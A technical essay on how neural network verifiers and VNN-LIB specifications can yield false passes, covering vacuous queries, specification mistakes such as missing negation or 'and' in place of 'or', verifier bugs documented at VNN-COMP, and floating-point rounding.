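In August 2023, Matthew Daggitt opened an issue on Marabou's public bug tracker titled "Constant inputs, no output constraints - Marabou returns unsat". The issue, which is labeled "bug", concerns the test with the output condition removed, applied to a region where each input's lower bound equals its upper bound.

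Such a region contains exactly one point, and the query doesn't restrict the network's output there, so the right answer is sat. Marabou's unsat was therefore a false pass rather than a vacuous one, since a vacuous pass is logically correct. Someone who ran only this test might have concluded that the precondition was empty and looked for a mistake in the query. Comparing the bounds by hand prevents this error, because equal lower and upper bounds still allow one value.

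Constant inputs appear whenever a robustness property lets only some of the coordinates vary, and the sample query that Roy and colleagues use to illustrate the old version of VNN-LIB fixes its inputs at zero. A fault like this could plausibly arise in preprocessing, where Marabou eliminates constant variables and renumbers the rest. If the same fault could also affect queries that do have an output condition, it would turn real counterexamples into passes, and the resulting "unsat" would look the same as a correct one.

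A correct sat on this test is weaker evidence than a wrong unsat. Without an output condition, the first point the verifier's initial search tries satisfies the query, so the code that proves unsat may never run. The test is good at finding broken queries, parsers and preprocessors, but poor at finding errors in the proof search.

### Vacuous passes that somebody wanted

Beer and colleagues reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem. Later authors are more cautious. Purandare and Somenzi write that such properties "often" signal one, and Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem. They add that detecting vacuity takes a lot of computation under some definitions, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

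A vacuous pass can be harmless. Suppose a chip must halt whenever an error flag goes up, and its designers have ensured that the flag never does. The property then passes vacuously because the chip works as intended. Something similar can happen with networks, since VNN-LIB 2.0 allows queries about several networks at once. A query might require a controlling network to brake whenever a monitoring network raises an alarm. If the monitor never raises an alarm anywhere in the input region, the property passes vacuously, and the designers may have intended this.

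This objection has little force against the tests for local robustness, where the precondition is a box around an input the user chose. The user meant the box to contain at least that input, so an empty box is always a mistake. If a guard should never trigger, it is better to state that as its own property ("the monitor raises no alarm in this region") and verify it separately. A vacuity warning about the guarded property is then expected. Without that proof, users can't tell a well-designed guard from a monitor connected to the wrong input.

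Priya and colleagues' tool gave false vacuity warnings when an assertion had several copies and execution could reach only some of them, so they changed it to warn only if every copy was unreachable. A harder problem was that the compiler deletes code that can never run, including the assertions a vacuity check is supposed to find. They made the tool report these deletions, but most had nothing to do with the specification, and the reports were too noisy to act on. They describe this as an open challenge.

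Network verifiers produce many empty cases too. If a verifier splits case A on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, the negative half contains no input, because the difference is at least 0.2 throughout the box. Closing that half as unsat is correct and routine. Checking each half for vacuity would raise a false warning, so the check should use the precondition as the user wrote it, before the verifier simplifies or splits anything.

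## Specifications that say something other than what was meant

A query can pass every vacuity test and still encode the wrong property. Suppose someone means to write case C, which requires class 1, but types class 0 by mistake. The verifier then receives the query for case A and correctly returns unsat. The pass isn't vacuous, since other networks would fail the same query, and the verifier has no bug. But the user now believes that the network predicts class 1 throughout a box where it never does.

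Mistakes like this are hard to spot by reading the file. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that robustness takes one line of mathematics to state, but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for an image classifier. In practice a script writes those lines, so one wrong character in it can spoil every query in a benchmark.

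### Forgetting to negate

Verifiers search for counterexamples, and Cordeiro and colleagues count it among the weaknesses of VNN-LIB that users have to negate their properties by hand. Someone who forgets to do so would write the output condition of case C like this:

```
(assert (and (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_1 Y_2)))
```

This specification describes the output the user wants. Unsat therefore means that the network predicts class 1 nowhere in the box. This is the worst possible result, but the user reads it as a pass. Case A, the only true property of the four, returns sat and looks like a failure.

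Published accounts of the VNN-LIB format differ on what a file specifies. Ladner and colleagues treat a file as the definition of a counterexample. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a formula for the property itself, which requires every input in the region to have an output that meets the output constraints. Anyone who wrote a file from this formula and gave it to a competition tool would misread the verdict.

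CAISAR, a CEA-List platform that translates specifications for nine verifiers, once had a related error. It read Marabou's "sat" as "valid" and "unsat" as "invalid" until Alberti's code change, *Rework Marabou support in terms of satisfiability*, swapped the two and added a function that negates the goal. The added function suggests that CAISAR had been sending the goal to Marabou without negating it. If so, CAISAR would have called a property valid as soon as one input satisfied it. Case B would then pass, because the network classifies the centre correctly, while C and D would rightly fail. A test on misclassified inputs alone would have missed the error.

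The same change restricts the search for "sat" to the start of a line. Because "unsat" contains "sat", a script that looks for "sat" anywhere in a verifier's output will find it in both answers, and if the script counts a match as success, every property passes.

### "And" in place of "or"

Negating a property also turns "and" into "or". For case D, which requires class 2, the correct output condition and the faulty one are:

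```
correct:  (assert (or  (>= Y_0 Y_2) (>= Y_1 Y_2)))
faulty:   (assert (and (>= Y_0 Y_2) (>= Y_1 Y_2)))
```

Putting the two comparisons on separate assert lines has the same effect as joining them with "and", because all assertions in a file must hold at the same time.

For a required class $c$, an input $x$ satisfies the faulty query exactly when

$$f_i(x) \ge f_c(x) \quad \text{for every } i \neq c,$$

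that is, when the required class has the lowest logit of all, or ties for it. In case D the logits at the centre are (0.4, 0, 0.1), so class 2 is in the middle. It stays there throughout the box, and the verifier correctly returns unsat to the faulty query. Case C still fails, because class 1 has the lowest logit.

With $K$ classes, the true label of a misclassified input can rank anywhere from 2nd to $K$th. If all these ranks are equally likely, it comes last with probability $1/(K-1)$. With ten classes, the centre is then a counterexample to the faulty query for only one misclassified input in nine. The other eight pass unless the network ranks the true label last at some other point in the box. The real proportion of misclassified inputs whose centre is a counterexample is probably smaller, because a network that misses the true label often ranks it second or third.

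Correctly classified inputs pass even more easily, since a perturbation would have to move the correct class from first place to last to make them fail. At a very small radius, a network with an accuracy of 60% would reach a verified accuracy of about 60% + (8/9 × 40%), or 95.6%. Comparing verified accuracy with ordinary accuracy would immediately reveal the mistake.

What makes the mistake easy is that "and" is right for other properties. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified 45 prototype networks for it. Each network scores five pieces of advice (Clear-of-Conflict, Weak Left, Weak Right, Strong Left and Strong Right), and the lowest score wins. One property requires the network to advise Strong Right when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another forbids Clear-of-Conflict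 when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. With the outputs numbered from 0 in the order above, their output conditions are:

```
must be Strong Right:
(assert (or  (<= Y_0 Y_4) (<= Y_1 Y_4) (<= Y_2 Y_4) (<= Y_3 Y_4)))

must not be Clear-of-Conflict:
(assert (and (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_2) (<= Y_0 Y_3) (<= Y_0 Y_4)))
```

Copying the "must not" pattern to write a "must" property produces the faulty query. A property that forbids both strong turns needs two "and" groups joined by "or".

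The mistake can also happen after the verifier has finished. CAISAR has to split a disjunction into several Marabou queries and combine the answers. Before the change that Alberti made, a single "valid" among them was enough to make the whole property valid. (A verifier may also mishandle an "or" that the user wrote correctly, but that is a bug.)

### Reversed inequalities and lowest scores

With its inequalities reversed, the output condition of case C becomes:

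```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_2 Y_1)))
```

The verifier now looks for a point where class 1 scores at least as high as one of the other classes. No such point exists in the box, so case C passes. Someone who believes that the lowest score wins would write the same query deliberately.

In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the danger is the opposite confusion, assuming that the highest does. The output conditions of two of its properties differ only in the direction of the inequalities. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives them as "the score for Clear-of-Conflict is never maximal", meaning that it is never the least likely advice, and "is not minimal", meaning that the network never gives it. Reversing the inequalities in either one produces a property that an expert might well have written on purpose.

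MathWorks changes the networks instead. In its *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a conversion function multiplies the last layer by −1, so that standard functions that pick the highest score give the right advice. The properties and verifier settings then have to change to match. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* changes "minimum" in the original properties to "maximum", and an upper limit of 1500 on one score to a lower limit of −1500. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* also switches one of the verifier's settings from "max" to "min". Missing any of these changes would mix the two conventions.

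Ties cause a smaller version of the same problem. A robustness example by Alberti and colleagues requires the logit of the true label to be greater than or equal to every other logit. A network that gives all classes the same logit would satisfy this for every label. Requiring the true label's logit to be strictly greater excludes such ties. But Marabou's input has no strict comparisons, so Alberti's code replaces "less than $c$" with "at most $c - 0.00001$". To check that an output is at least 0, the verifier then searches for an output of at most −0.00001, so the property can pass even though the output falls to −0.000005.

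### Off by one

*SpecRepair* (2021) numbers the ACAS Xu outputs from 1, while *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) numbers them from 0, as VNN-LIB does. In *SpecRepair* the limit on the Clear-of-Conflict score is $y_1 \le 1500$. Anyone who copies the index unchanged limits the score for Weak Left instead:

```
intended:  (assert (> Y_0 1500))
written:   (assert (> Y_1 1500))
```

If a script shifts the required class for a whole test set, most correctly classified inputs fail. A misclassified input passes only if the network outputs the shifted class throughout the box, which is how case C turns into case A.

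ACAS Xu file names also use indices to identify the network, with one number for the previous advice and one for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. MathWorks says the time comes first, but in its example, "3_2", the 3 stands for Weak Right (third in the list of advice) and the 2 stands for 1 second (second in the list of times). Someone who wanted that network and followed the description would load "2_3" instead. They would have no obvious sign of the mistake, because that file exists and its network has the same input and output variables.

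A correct property can also be applied to the wrong networks. Like VNN-COMP, MathWorks tests all 45 networks against the property that forbids Clear-of-Conflict when an intruder is approaching, and the property fails on three. According to the list in *SpecRepair*, the original property leaves out exactly those three networks.

### Wrong units

Researchers usually state the perturbation radius for images in pixel units. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), for example, describes a benchmark with radii of 2/255 and 1/255, or two steps and one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. If preprocessing subtracts a mean and divides by $s$, the radius has to be divided by $s$ as well:

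$$\varepsilon_{\text{normalised}} = \varepsilon_{\text{pixel}} / s.$$

With $s = 0.25$, a radius of 2/255 becomes 8/255. A script that skips this step tests a box a quarter as wide as intended, equivalent to half a brightness level. In case B, if 0.3 is the correct normalised radius, the faulty query uses 0.075:

```
0.625 <= x1 <= 0.775,  0.225 <= x2 <= 0.375,  and (y1 >= y0 or y2 >= y0)
```

The smaller box contains no counterexample, so case B passes. C and D still fail, as they would at any radius.

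Unit errors can affect outputs too. The ACAS Xu networks exist in two versions, and MathWorks gives the conversion between them. VNN-COMP's version subtracts 7.52 from each score and divides by 373.95, so the limit of 1500 becomes 3.99. If someone kept 1500 for this version, the property would allow scores up to about 561,000 on the original scale. A network could still violate the property in principle, but hardly any would.

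The table shows the correct answer to each query after one of these mistakes.

| Query | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | unsat | sat | sat | sat |
| Property not negated | sat | sat | unsat | unsat |
| "And" for "or" | unsat | sat | sat | unsat |
| Inequalities reversed | sat | sat | unsat | sat |
| Required class one too low | invalid | invalid | unsat | sat |
| Radius a quarter of its size | unsat | unsat | sat | sat |

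None of these mistakes alone makes all four cases pass. If all four pass, the more likely explanations are a vacuous query, a script that misreads the answers or a bug in the verifier.

### The gap between the problem and the input vector

Unit errors can occur because people state requirements in terms of metres or photographs, while the network receives a vector of numbers that other code has already rescaled. Alberti and colleagues point out that this code runs outside the network and that VNN-LIB does not record it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the original quantities or images with proofs about the network's input vectors.

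Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "Yes" or "No", encoded as 0 and 1. The exact precondition is "$x = 0$ or $x = 1$", but verification with alternatives like this takes much more computation, so people usually write $0 \le x \le 1$. This range includes meaningless values such as 0.97. A pass still covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample may be an input that could never occur.

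The Vehicle language lets users write the property in the original units, together with the rescaling. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated car that has to stay on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. A small network receives the current and previous sensor readings, $p$ and $q$, and returns a change of velocity $v$. The property is that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, then

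$$-1.25 < v + 2p - q < 1.25.$$

The network doesn't receive metres, though. Its inputs are $x_0 = (p+4)/8$ and $x_1 = (q+4)/8$, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Substituting these into the property gives two ways to violate it, and Vehicle's compiler produces a Marabou query for each:

$$v + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \ge 5.25 \qquad \text{or} \qquad v + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \le 2.75.$$

Few people would see how those numbers relate to the road, but Vehicle translates any counterexample back into metres. Daggitt and colleagues have also proved, in the proof assistant Agda, that the translation into queries is sound.

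The proof doesn't cover what the user writes. If the specification's rescaling differs from the one in the car, Vehicle will faithfully verify the wrong system. Its types don't separate metres from rescaled values either. In the printed example both have the type `Input`, so the specification would still type-check if its author forgot to call the rescaling function. (A wrong name is easier to catch. The same listing declares an input as `currentPosition` and then uses `currentSensor`, which it never declares.)

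CAISAR also has a typed, high-level language. A specification can refer to a dataset directly and require the true label for each entry, so nobody has to copy labels into separate files. CAISAR supports many more verifiers than Vehicle, which sends its queries to Marabou. Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap, but Alberti and colleagues present CAISAR as bridging it too.

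### Complicated postconditions

Some properties are hard to write in a form that verifiers handle well, even when the user knows exactly what to ask. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) reports that VNN-LIB allows any combination of "and" and "or", but most leading verifiers work best with postconditions that use only one of them.

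One solution is to move the postcondition into the network. MathWorks does this for ACAS Xu because its verification function can check only robustness. Extra layers compute the highest of several scores, using $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. The ban on Clear-of-Conflict then becomes a robustness property of a network with two outputs, the Clear-of-Conflict score and the highest of the other four scores.

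Afzal and colleagues generalise the idea to any combination of linear conditions. The extra layers reduce the whole postcondition to a single comparison, $y \ge 0$ or $y > 0$, which any verifier can accept. This works because a sum of ReLUs is positive if any of its inputs is positive and zero otherwise. On 8,870 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters, the method clearly outperformed earlier encodings made for particular properties.

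Their main application shows that even a sound translation can slightly change the meaning of a specification. They want to ignore counterexamples in which the network has little confidence, say below 80%. Confidence involves exponentials, so they replace this condition with a linear one, which requires the highest logit to lead the next by less than $\delta = -\ln(100/80 - 1) \approx 1.39$. Any output that meets the linear condition has a confidence below 80%, so a pass is safe. But with ten classes, an output that doesn't meet it can have a confidence as low as about 31%. The verifier can therefore report a failure because of an output that the user meant to ignore.

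### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can catch

Ladner and colleagues report that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had a loose syntax and no standard parser, so every team had to write its own. The format also assumed a single network, so users who wanted to compare two had to merge them into one file first. Roy and colleagues observe that the verified file was then no longer the one in use.

Along with its formal grammar, version 2.0 has a type system and shared parsers for several programming languages. Each file declares its networks, with the number type and shape of every input and output. Without the version line and the input bounds, case A looks like this:

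```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,3]))
(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

Adoption was quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a 2.0 version, and some in the extended track had only a 2.0 version. The tools could handle most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 for anything they didn't support. The organisers hope to use only version 2.0 next year.

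A type checker for this format rejects undeclared variables, comparisons between different number types, and indices outside the declared shape. A script that numbers all three outputs from 1 will refer to `Y[0,3]`, which doesn't exist, so the checker will catch it. But if only the required class is off by one, the index usually stays within range and the checker accepts the query.

Type checking also misses the other mistakes in this section. Roy and colleagues use one typing rule for both "and" and "or", and one for all six comparisons, so a query stays valid if "and" is swapped with "or" or one comparison with another. A pixel radius and a normalised radius both have type `float32`. Declared names don't help either, because the format matches inputs and outputs to the network file by their order, so that users don't have to rewrite queries whenever a tool renames something. Two inputs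 of the same type and shape can therefore be swapped unnoticed.

A person can catch some of what the type checker misses, without a network or a verifier. The output condition consists of only a few comparisons, so a person can try it on made-up logits and check that it is true exactly when the output is bad. For case D, the logits (0.4, 0, 0.1) should count as a failure because class 2 doesn't have the highest value. The correct condition is true for these logits, but the version with "and" is false.

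## Bugs in the verifier that turn failures into passes

Even a correct query can get a wrong answer if the verifier has a bug. To reach unsat, a verifier discards parts of the box, combinations of ReLU phases, and alternatives in the output condition until none remain. If it discards the only counterexample, the result is a false pass. Discarding too little is safer, because it makes the tool slow or inconclusive, or raises a false alarm. Bugs that cause false passes can occur at every stage, from reading the files to printing the answer.

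### Reading the network and the property

The verifier first translates the ONNX file into its own form. If this translation is wrong, the later stages may work perfectly and still prove something about a different function. Suppose a verifier reads the constant 0.1 in the example network as 1. In case D, another class would then need a logit of at least 1 to beat class 2, but $y_0$ never exceeds 0.6 in the box, so the verifier returns unsat, which is a false pass. The same misreading turns case A into a false alarm, which a single run of the real network would expose.

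Marabou has two readers for ONNX network files, one written in C++ and the other in Python. In February 2024 Matthew Daggitt reported on Marabou's issue tracker that they gave different results for the same file, `maxpool.onnx`. (Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window of its input.) At least one reader must have been wrong, so a verdict could depend on which one a user's script called. Such a mismatch can cause false alarms as easily as false passes. Daggitt had already reported a minor bug in how the readers handled networks with constant outputs. He had also asked for much stricter checks of ONNX attributes, which are an operation's settings, such as how far a pooling window moves at each step. A reader that ignores an attribute builds a different network without warning the user, which is worse than the delay caused by stopping with an error.

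A verifier that misreads a property checks the wrong one, just as it would if the query file contained a mistake, but inspecting the file won't reveal the error. Brix and colleagues attribute all 35 penalties that NeuralSAT received at VNN-COMP 2023 to wrongly parsed constraints. They write that the errors occurred in a benchmark of networks for computer systems, but their detailed scores list all 35 under a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 queries in that benchmark, so at least 32 of NeuralSAT's errors concerned properties that really fail. Each of those 32 was either a false pass or an alarm with an invalid counterexample, but the published scores don't show which.

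### Bounding each operation

For every type of operation, a verifier needs a rule that turns bounds on the inputs into bounds on the outputs. Zhou and colleagues found a faulty rule by using SoundnessBench, whose networks contain planted counterexamples that attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false passes on two networks with average pooling, which replaces each window of values with its mean. One network had a single instance with a planted counterexample, and both tools passed it. The other had nine such instances. α,β-CROWN passed nine of them when it split on neurons and six when it split on inputs, while NeuralSAT passed nine and three, respectively.

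The cause was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. It computed them as if a pooling window always moved by its own width, so that windows never overlapped. The windows in these networks moved by a different amount, so the library returned wrong bounds without warning.

A simplified example shows how overlap matters. Take three values and a window of width two that moves one place at a time. The two averages add up to

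$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + \frac{x_2+x_3}{2} = \frac{x_1}{2} + x_2 + \frac{x_3}{2}.$$

If each value can fall by 0.1, this sum can fall by 0.2. A calculation that counts $x_2$ in only one window allows a fall of 0.15. Suppose the margin is this sum plus a constant, and equals 0.18 at the centre. The margin's true minimum is −0.02, so the property fails, but the faulty calculation gives a lower bound of 0.03, so the verifier reports a pass.

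Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases with the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Until then, both could return the same false pass because they used the same faulty code.

A bounding bug doesn't always produce false passes straight away. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shrink all input and intermediate bounds towards the values at the centre, then tested them on four convolutional networks with 36 planted counterexamples in total. The first false pass appeared only when the bounds had shrunk by 26%, and one network needed almost 50%, even though shrinking the input box by little more than 2% excludes the planted counterexamples. With less shrinking, the bounds were probably still too loose to prove anything within the time limit of 100 seconds. A smaller bug of this kind could go unnoticed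 for years because the tool times out, and start to produce false passes when somebody makes the tool faster.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier that splits the box has to account for every piece. Suppose it cuts the box of case B at $x_1 = 0.8$. All the counterexamples are in the lower piece, because $x_1 - x_2 \le 0.1$ requires $x_1 \le 0.7$. If a bug makes the verifier skip that piece, it correctly proves the other one and returns unsat for the whole box. Skipping one piece would not hide the failures in cases C and D, where every point is a counterexample.

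Zhou and colleagues also made the two verifiers drop a random share of the new pieces in each round of splitting. The first false passes appeared when this share reached between 38% and 45%, depending on the network and the tool. At 46%, every instance had become a false pass. The thresholds are probably so high and so close together because of how the search grows. If each split produces two pieces and the bug drops a share $\beta$ of them, then on average

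$$2(1-\beta)$$

pieces survive. While this number is well above 1, open pieces multiply faster than the bug removes them, and the run times out. As $\beta$ approaches one half, the search dies out and the verifier returns unsat whatever the property. So a bug that loses only an occasional piece would probably go unnoticed in this test.

### Calling an external solver

Many verifiers hand part of the work to a general-purpose optimiser, often the commercial program Gurobi. The verifier writes the counterexample query as a list of constraints, and the optimiser looks for a point that satisfies them all. If the optimiser returns "infeasible", the verifier reports unsat. That result is correct only if the constraints admit every real counterexample and the optimiser handles them correctly.

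Marabou passed all 200 vision transformer instances at VNN-COMP 2023. α,β-CROWN, the only other tool with results there, passed 79. These networks contain softmax operations and products of two computed values. According to Brix and colleagues, Marabou propagated bounds through them, then encoded the problem in Gurobi, which could report "Infeasible" on queries where counterexamples were expected. This step was behind Marabou's perfect result.

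Nobody knows how many of the 200 passes were false. If α,β-CROWN's 79 passes are correct, at most 121 were false. Without a valid counterexample, the organisers had no basis under the rules for a penalty, so Marabou received the full 10 points for each pass, or 2,000 in total. An incorrect answer lost 150 points, so counterexamples to 13 of the instances would have made its total negative.

The benchmark accounted for 200 of the 466 passes that Marabou reported in the scored part of the competition, and 100 of its 594.1 points. Marabou finished second, ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0. Without this benchmark it would have had 494.1 points and come fourth. The problem became known after the competition. The organisers left the scores unchanged, but added a note to the results table and said they might update the results in a future version.

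SoundnessBench later confirmed that the 2023 version of Marabou gave false passes on vision transformers. Marabou passed 19 of the 20 instances with planted counterexamples and all 20 without them, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could not prove any of the 40. Marabou also passed all ten instances with planted counterexamples on a convolutional network with tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but none of the eight on a similar tanh network with smaller inputs.

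The exact cause is less certain than the organisers' note implies. They attribute the problem to "an issue in Gurobi", but Marabou's developers told Zhou and colleagues only that they suspected bugs in the interaction with Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems. That would fit the false passes on transformers, which multiply variables together and so produce quadratic terms. It is less clear why a tanh network would be affected, unless Marabou's encoding introduces such products. The 2024 version gave no false passes on SoundnessBench, but this isn't evidence that the bug was fixed, because that version no longer supported vision transformers and didn't prove any tanh instance, whether or not the property held.

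### Combining partial results

A verifier that checks the alternatives in a robustness query separately must then combine the answers. Troxell and colleagues found one that combined them incorrectly. They describe it as popular and open-source but withheld its name because their paper was under anonymous review.

The bug was in a presolve routine, which makes a first attempt at the query before the main search. This one used mixed-integer programming, which can represent the on or off state of a ReLU as a variable that must be 0 or 1. In outline, the routine behaved like this:

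```
for each alternative:
    status = check(alternative)
return status
```

Each new status overwrites the last, so only the final alternative counts. A false pass required four conditions:

- the output condition had several alternatives;
- at least one alternative before the last was feasible, so that a counterexample existed;
- the last alternative was infeasible;
- the user had this presolve routine switched on.

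Case D meets the first three. Its output condition is `(or (>= Y_0 Y_2) (>= Y_1 Y_2))`. The routine first checks whether $y_0$ can reach $y_2$. It can, since $y_0$ is 0.4 and $y_2$ is 0.1 at the centre of the box, so the status becomes sat. The routine then checks whether $y_1$ can reach $y_2$. This is impossible because $y_1$ is 0 throughout the box, so the routine changes the status to unsat and returns it.

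If the two alternatives are swapped, the same routine returns sat, and it also gives the right answer in cases B and C, where both alternatives are feasible. With ten classes, the bug would cause many false passes. Suppose the network ranks the true label second, so that only one rival beats it at the centre, and that this rival is equally likely to be any of the nine. Then it is checked last for only one in nine such inputs. At a very small radius, the other eight in nine would falsely pass.

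The fix returns sat as soon as one alternative is feasible, and unsat only if every alternative is infeasible:

```
unresolved = false
for each alternative:
    status = check(alternative)
    if status is sat: return sat
    if status is unknown: unresolved = true
if unresolved: return unknown
return unsat
```

The faulty routine returned sat only if the last alternative was feasible. Because one feasible alternative is enough to make the whole query satisfiable, its sat answers were always correct, and checking its counterexamples would never have revealed the bug. The 225 instances in the main experiment couldn't reveal it either, because the correct answer to all of them is unsat. A separate test exposed the bug by computing a network's exact robustness radius and then querying a slightly larger one. The developers have since corrected the routine.

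### Reporting the answer

The verifier's last step is to report its internal result in a form that a person or script can read. The main risk here is that a run without a result looks like a proof. An example in Marabou's documentation sets a lower bound of 6 on an output and expects the solver to return some values, which means sat. It then raises the bound to 7 and expects an empty result, which means unsat. A script that copies this test will read any empty result as a pass, including one from a crash or timeout if those also return no values. Accepting only an explicit unsat is safer. In March 2024, a user complained on the issue tracker that failed queries ended in an unknown "error" rather than sat or unsat, which is inconvenient but would not be mistaken for a proof.

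The table shows how a verifier with one of these faults would answer the four cases if it didn't search for counterexamples first.

| Fault | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unsat | sat | sat | sat |
| Constant 0.1 read as 1 | sat | sat | sat | unsat |
| Input radius shrunk by 60% | unsat | unsat | sat | sat |
| Box cut two thirds of the way along $x_1$, lower piece lost | unsat | unsat | sat | sat |
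| Only the last alternative counts | unsat | sat | sat | unsat |
| Solver always answers "infeasible" | unsat | unsat | unsat | unsat |
| Empty result read as unsat, every run crashes | unsat | unsat | unsat | unsat |

The faults in the middle rows affect only some queries, so a verifier with one of them can still refute many false properties. If every query in a run passes, that suggests a more general failure, such as a solver or script that always gives the same answer.

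### Tools that are unsound by design

SobolBox can give false passes even when its code works as intended, because its unsat answers rest on sampled outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, it spreads sample points evenly over the input region, starts an optimiser from the most extreme ones, and takes the highest and lowest outputs it finds as the output range. If the network breaks the property only in a narrow spike that both the samples and the optimiser miss, SobolBox gives a false pass.

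The developer acknowledges this. When SobolBox uses its separate search method for binary inputs and outputs, it never returns unsat, because a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, normally computes sound bounds, but for larger networks it can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Users can accept either method if they know which one was used, but a results file that contains only "unsat" doesn't show whether the answer came from a proof, a statistical estimate or a search that found nothing.

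### Why false passes last longer than false alarms

False passes, unlike false alarms, come with no input to test. They also look like good performance. Marabou's false passes earned it second place, whereas a tool that raises false alarms loses points, which prompts its developers to look for the cause. Because the quick search for counterexamples runs first, the code that proves unsat runs mainly on queries with no known counterexample to check the answer against.

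Some documented false alarms fit this argument. At VNN-COMP 2023, NNV received 41 penalties on an unscored benchmark of object-detection networks. The rules penalised a pass only if some entrant had a valid counterexample, and no entrant had one for those queries, so all 41 penalties must have been for alarms without a valid counterexample. The automatic scoring detected them. At the 2026 competition, a last-minute bug in a new verifier called Agate produced invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, had fixed the bug and improved the tests by the time the competition report appeared.

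Troxell and colleagues got five false alarms from Marabou, two from NeuralSAT and one from nnenum on their 225 true properties, and they describe the numerical problems behind them as previously unreported. They attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, for example when the perturbation radius was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the property holds. So close to that limit, rounding can also affect the check of a counterexample, which makes a false alarm harder to detect.

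Not all false passes last long, either. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the Marabou problem within five months of the competition. The team had good reason to look, because it had proved only 79 of the same 200 properties. None of these accounts includes how long the bug had existed before anyone noticed it, so we can't tell from them which kind lasts longer on average. They also cover only the bugs that somebody found, and any such list will underrepresent false passes if they are harder to detect.

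## Rounding error: proofs about a network that is not the one that runs

A verifier with no bugs can still give a false pass because of rounding. Its proof usually covers a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the network people actually run rounds its results.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which means a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent that places the point. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Imagine a machine that keeps three decimal digits. Between 1,000 and 10,000 it can store only multiples of 10. Suppose a network's margin is the sum

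$$1000 + 4 + 4 - 1000 - 5 = 3.$$

Adding from left to right, the machine rounds 1004 to 1000 twice and ends at −5. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1008 to 1010 and ends at 5. The exact margin is positive, so the required class should win, but another class wins when the machine adds from left to right.

Real formats behave the same way with more digits. Single precision (32 bits), the usual format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision (64 bits) keeps 53. Szász and colleagues give the example $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. The order in which a long sum's terms are added can depend on the processor, the software library, and how many inputs the network handles at once.

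On the small example network, rounding matters only at a tie. At (0.7, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.3), the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is exactly 0.1, so classes 0 and 2 have equal logits. A computer can't store these decimals exactly. In double precision, the difference is slightly below 0.1 at the first point, so the network predicts class 2, and slightly above 0.1 at the second, so it predicts class 0. The errors are about $3 \times 10^{-17}$, while the lowest margin in case A is 0.1 and the margin at the centre of case C is −0.4, so errors this small can't explain a pass on an input that the network clearly misclassifies.

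### Two ways for rounding to spoil a proof

The verifier itself may round. If the true lowest margin in a box is −10⁻⁹ but the verifier calculates +10⁻⁹, its proof is wrong even for the ideal network. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier removes this error.

The deployed network also rounds, and exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't remove that error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified program that calculates in exact fractions. It certifies an input if the margin is larger than an estimate of the most it could fall within the radius. The estimate is cautious, but a search still found 30 counterexamples for each of three image networks running in single precision. The radii were tiny, between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but the certificates were false for the programs that ran.

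Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed.

### The first demonstrations

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, obtained false passes on networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained two small convolutional networks to be robust, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the query into a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. For each dataset, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had passed and adjusted the brightness of each until it was almost exactly at the limit of what MIPVerify would pass. Then they searched the box around each adjusted image for an input that the running network classified differently.

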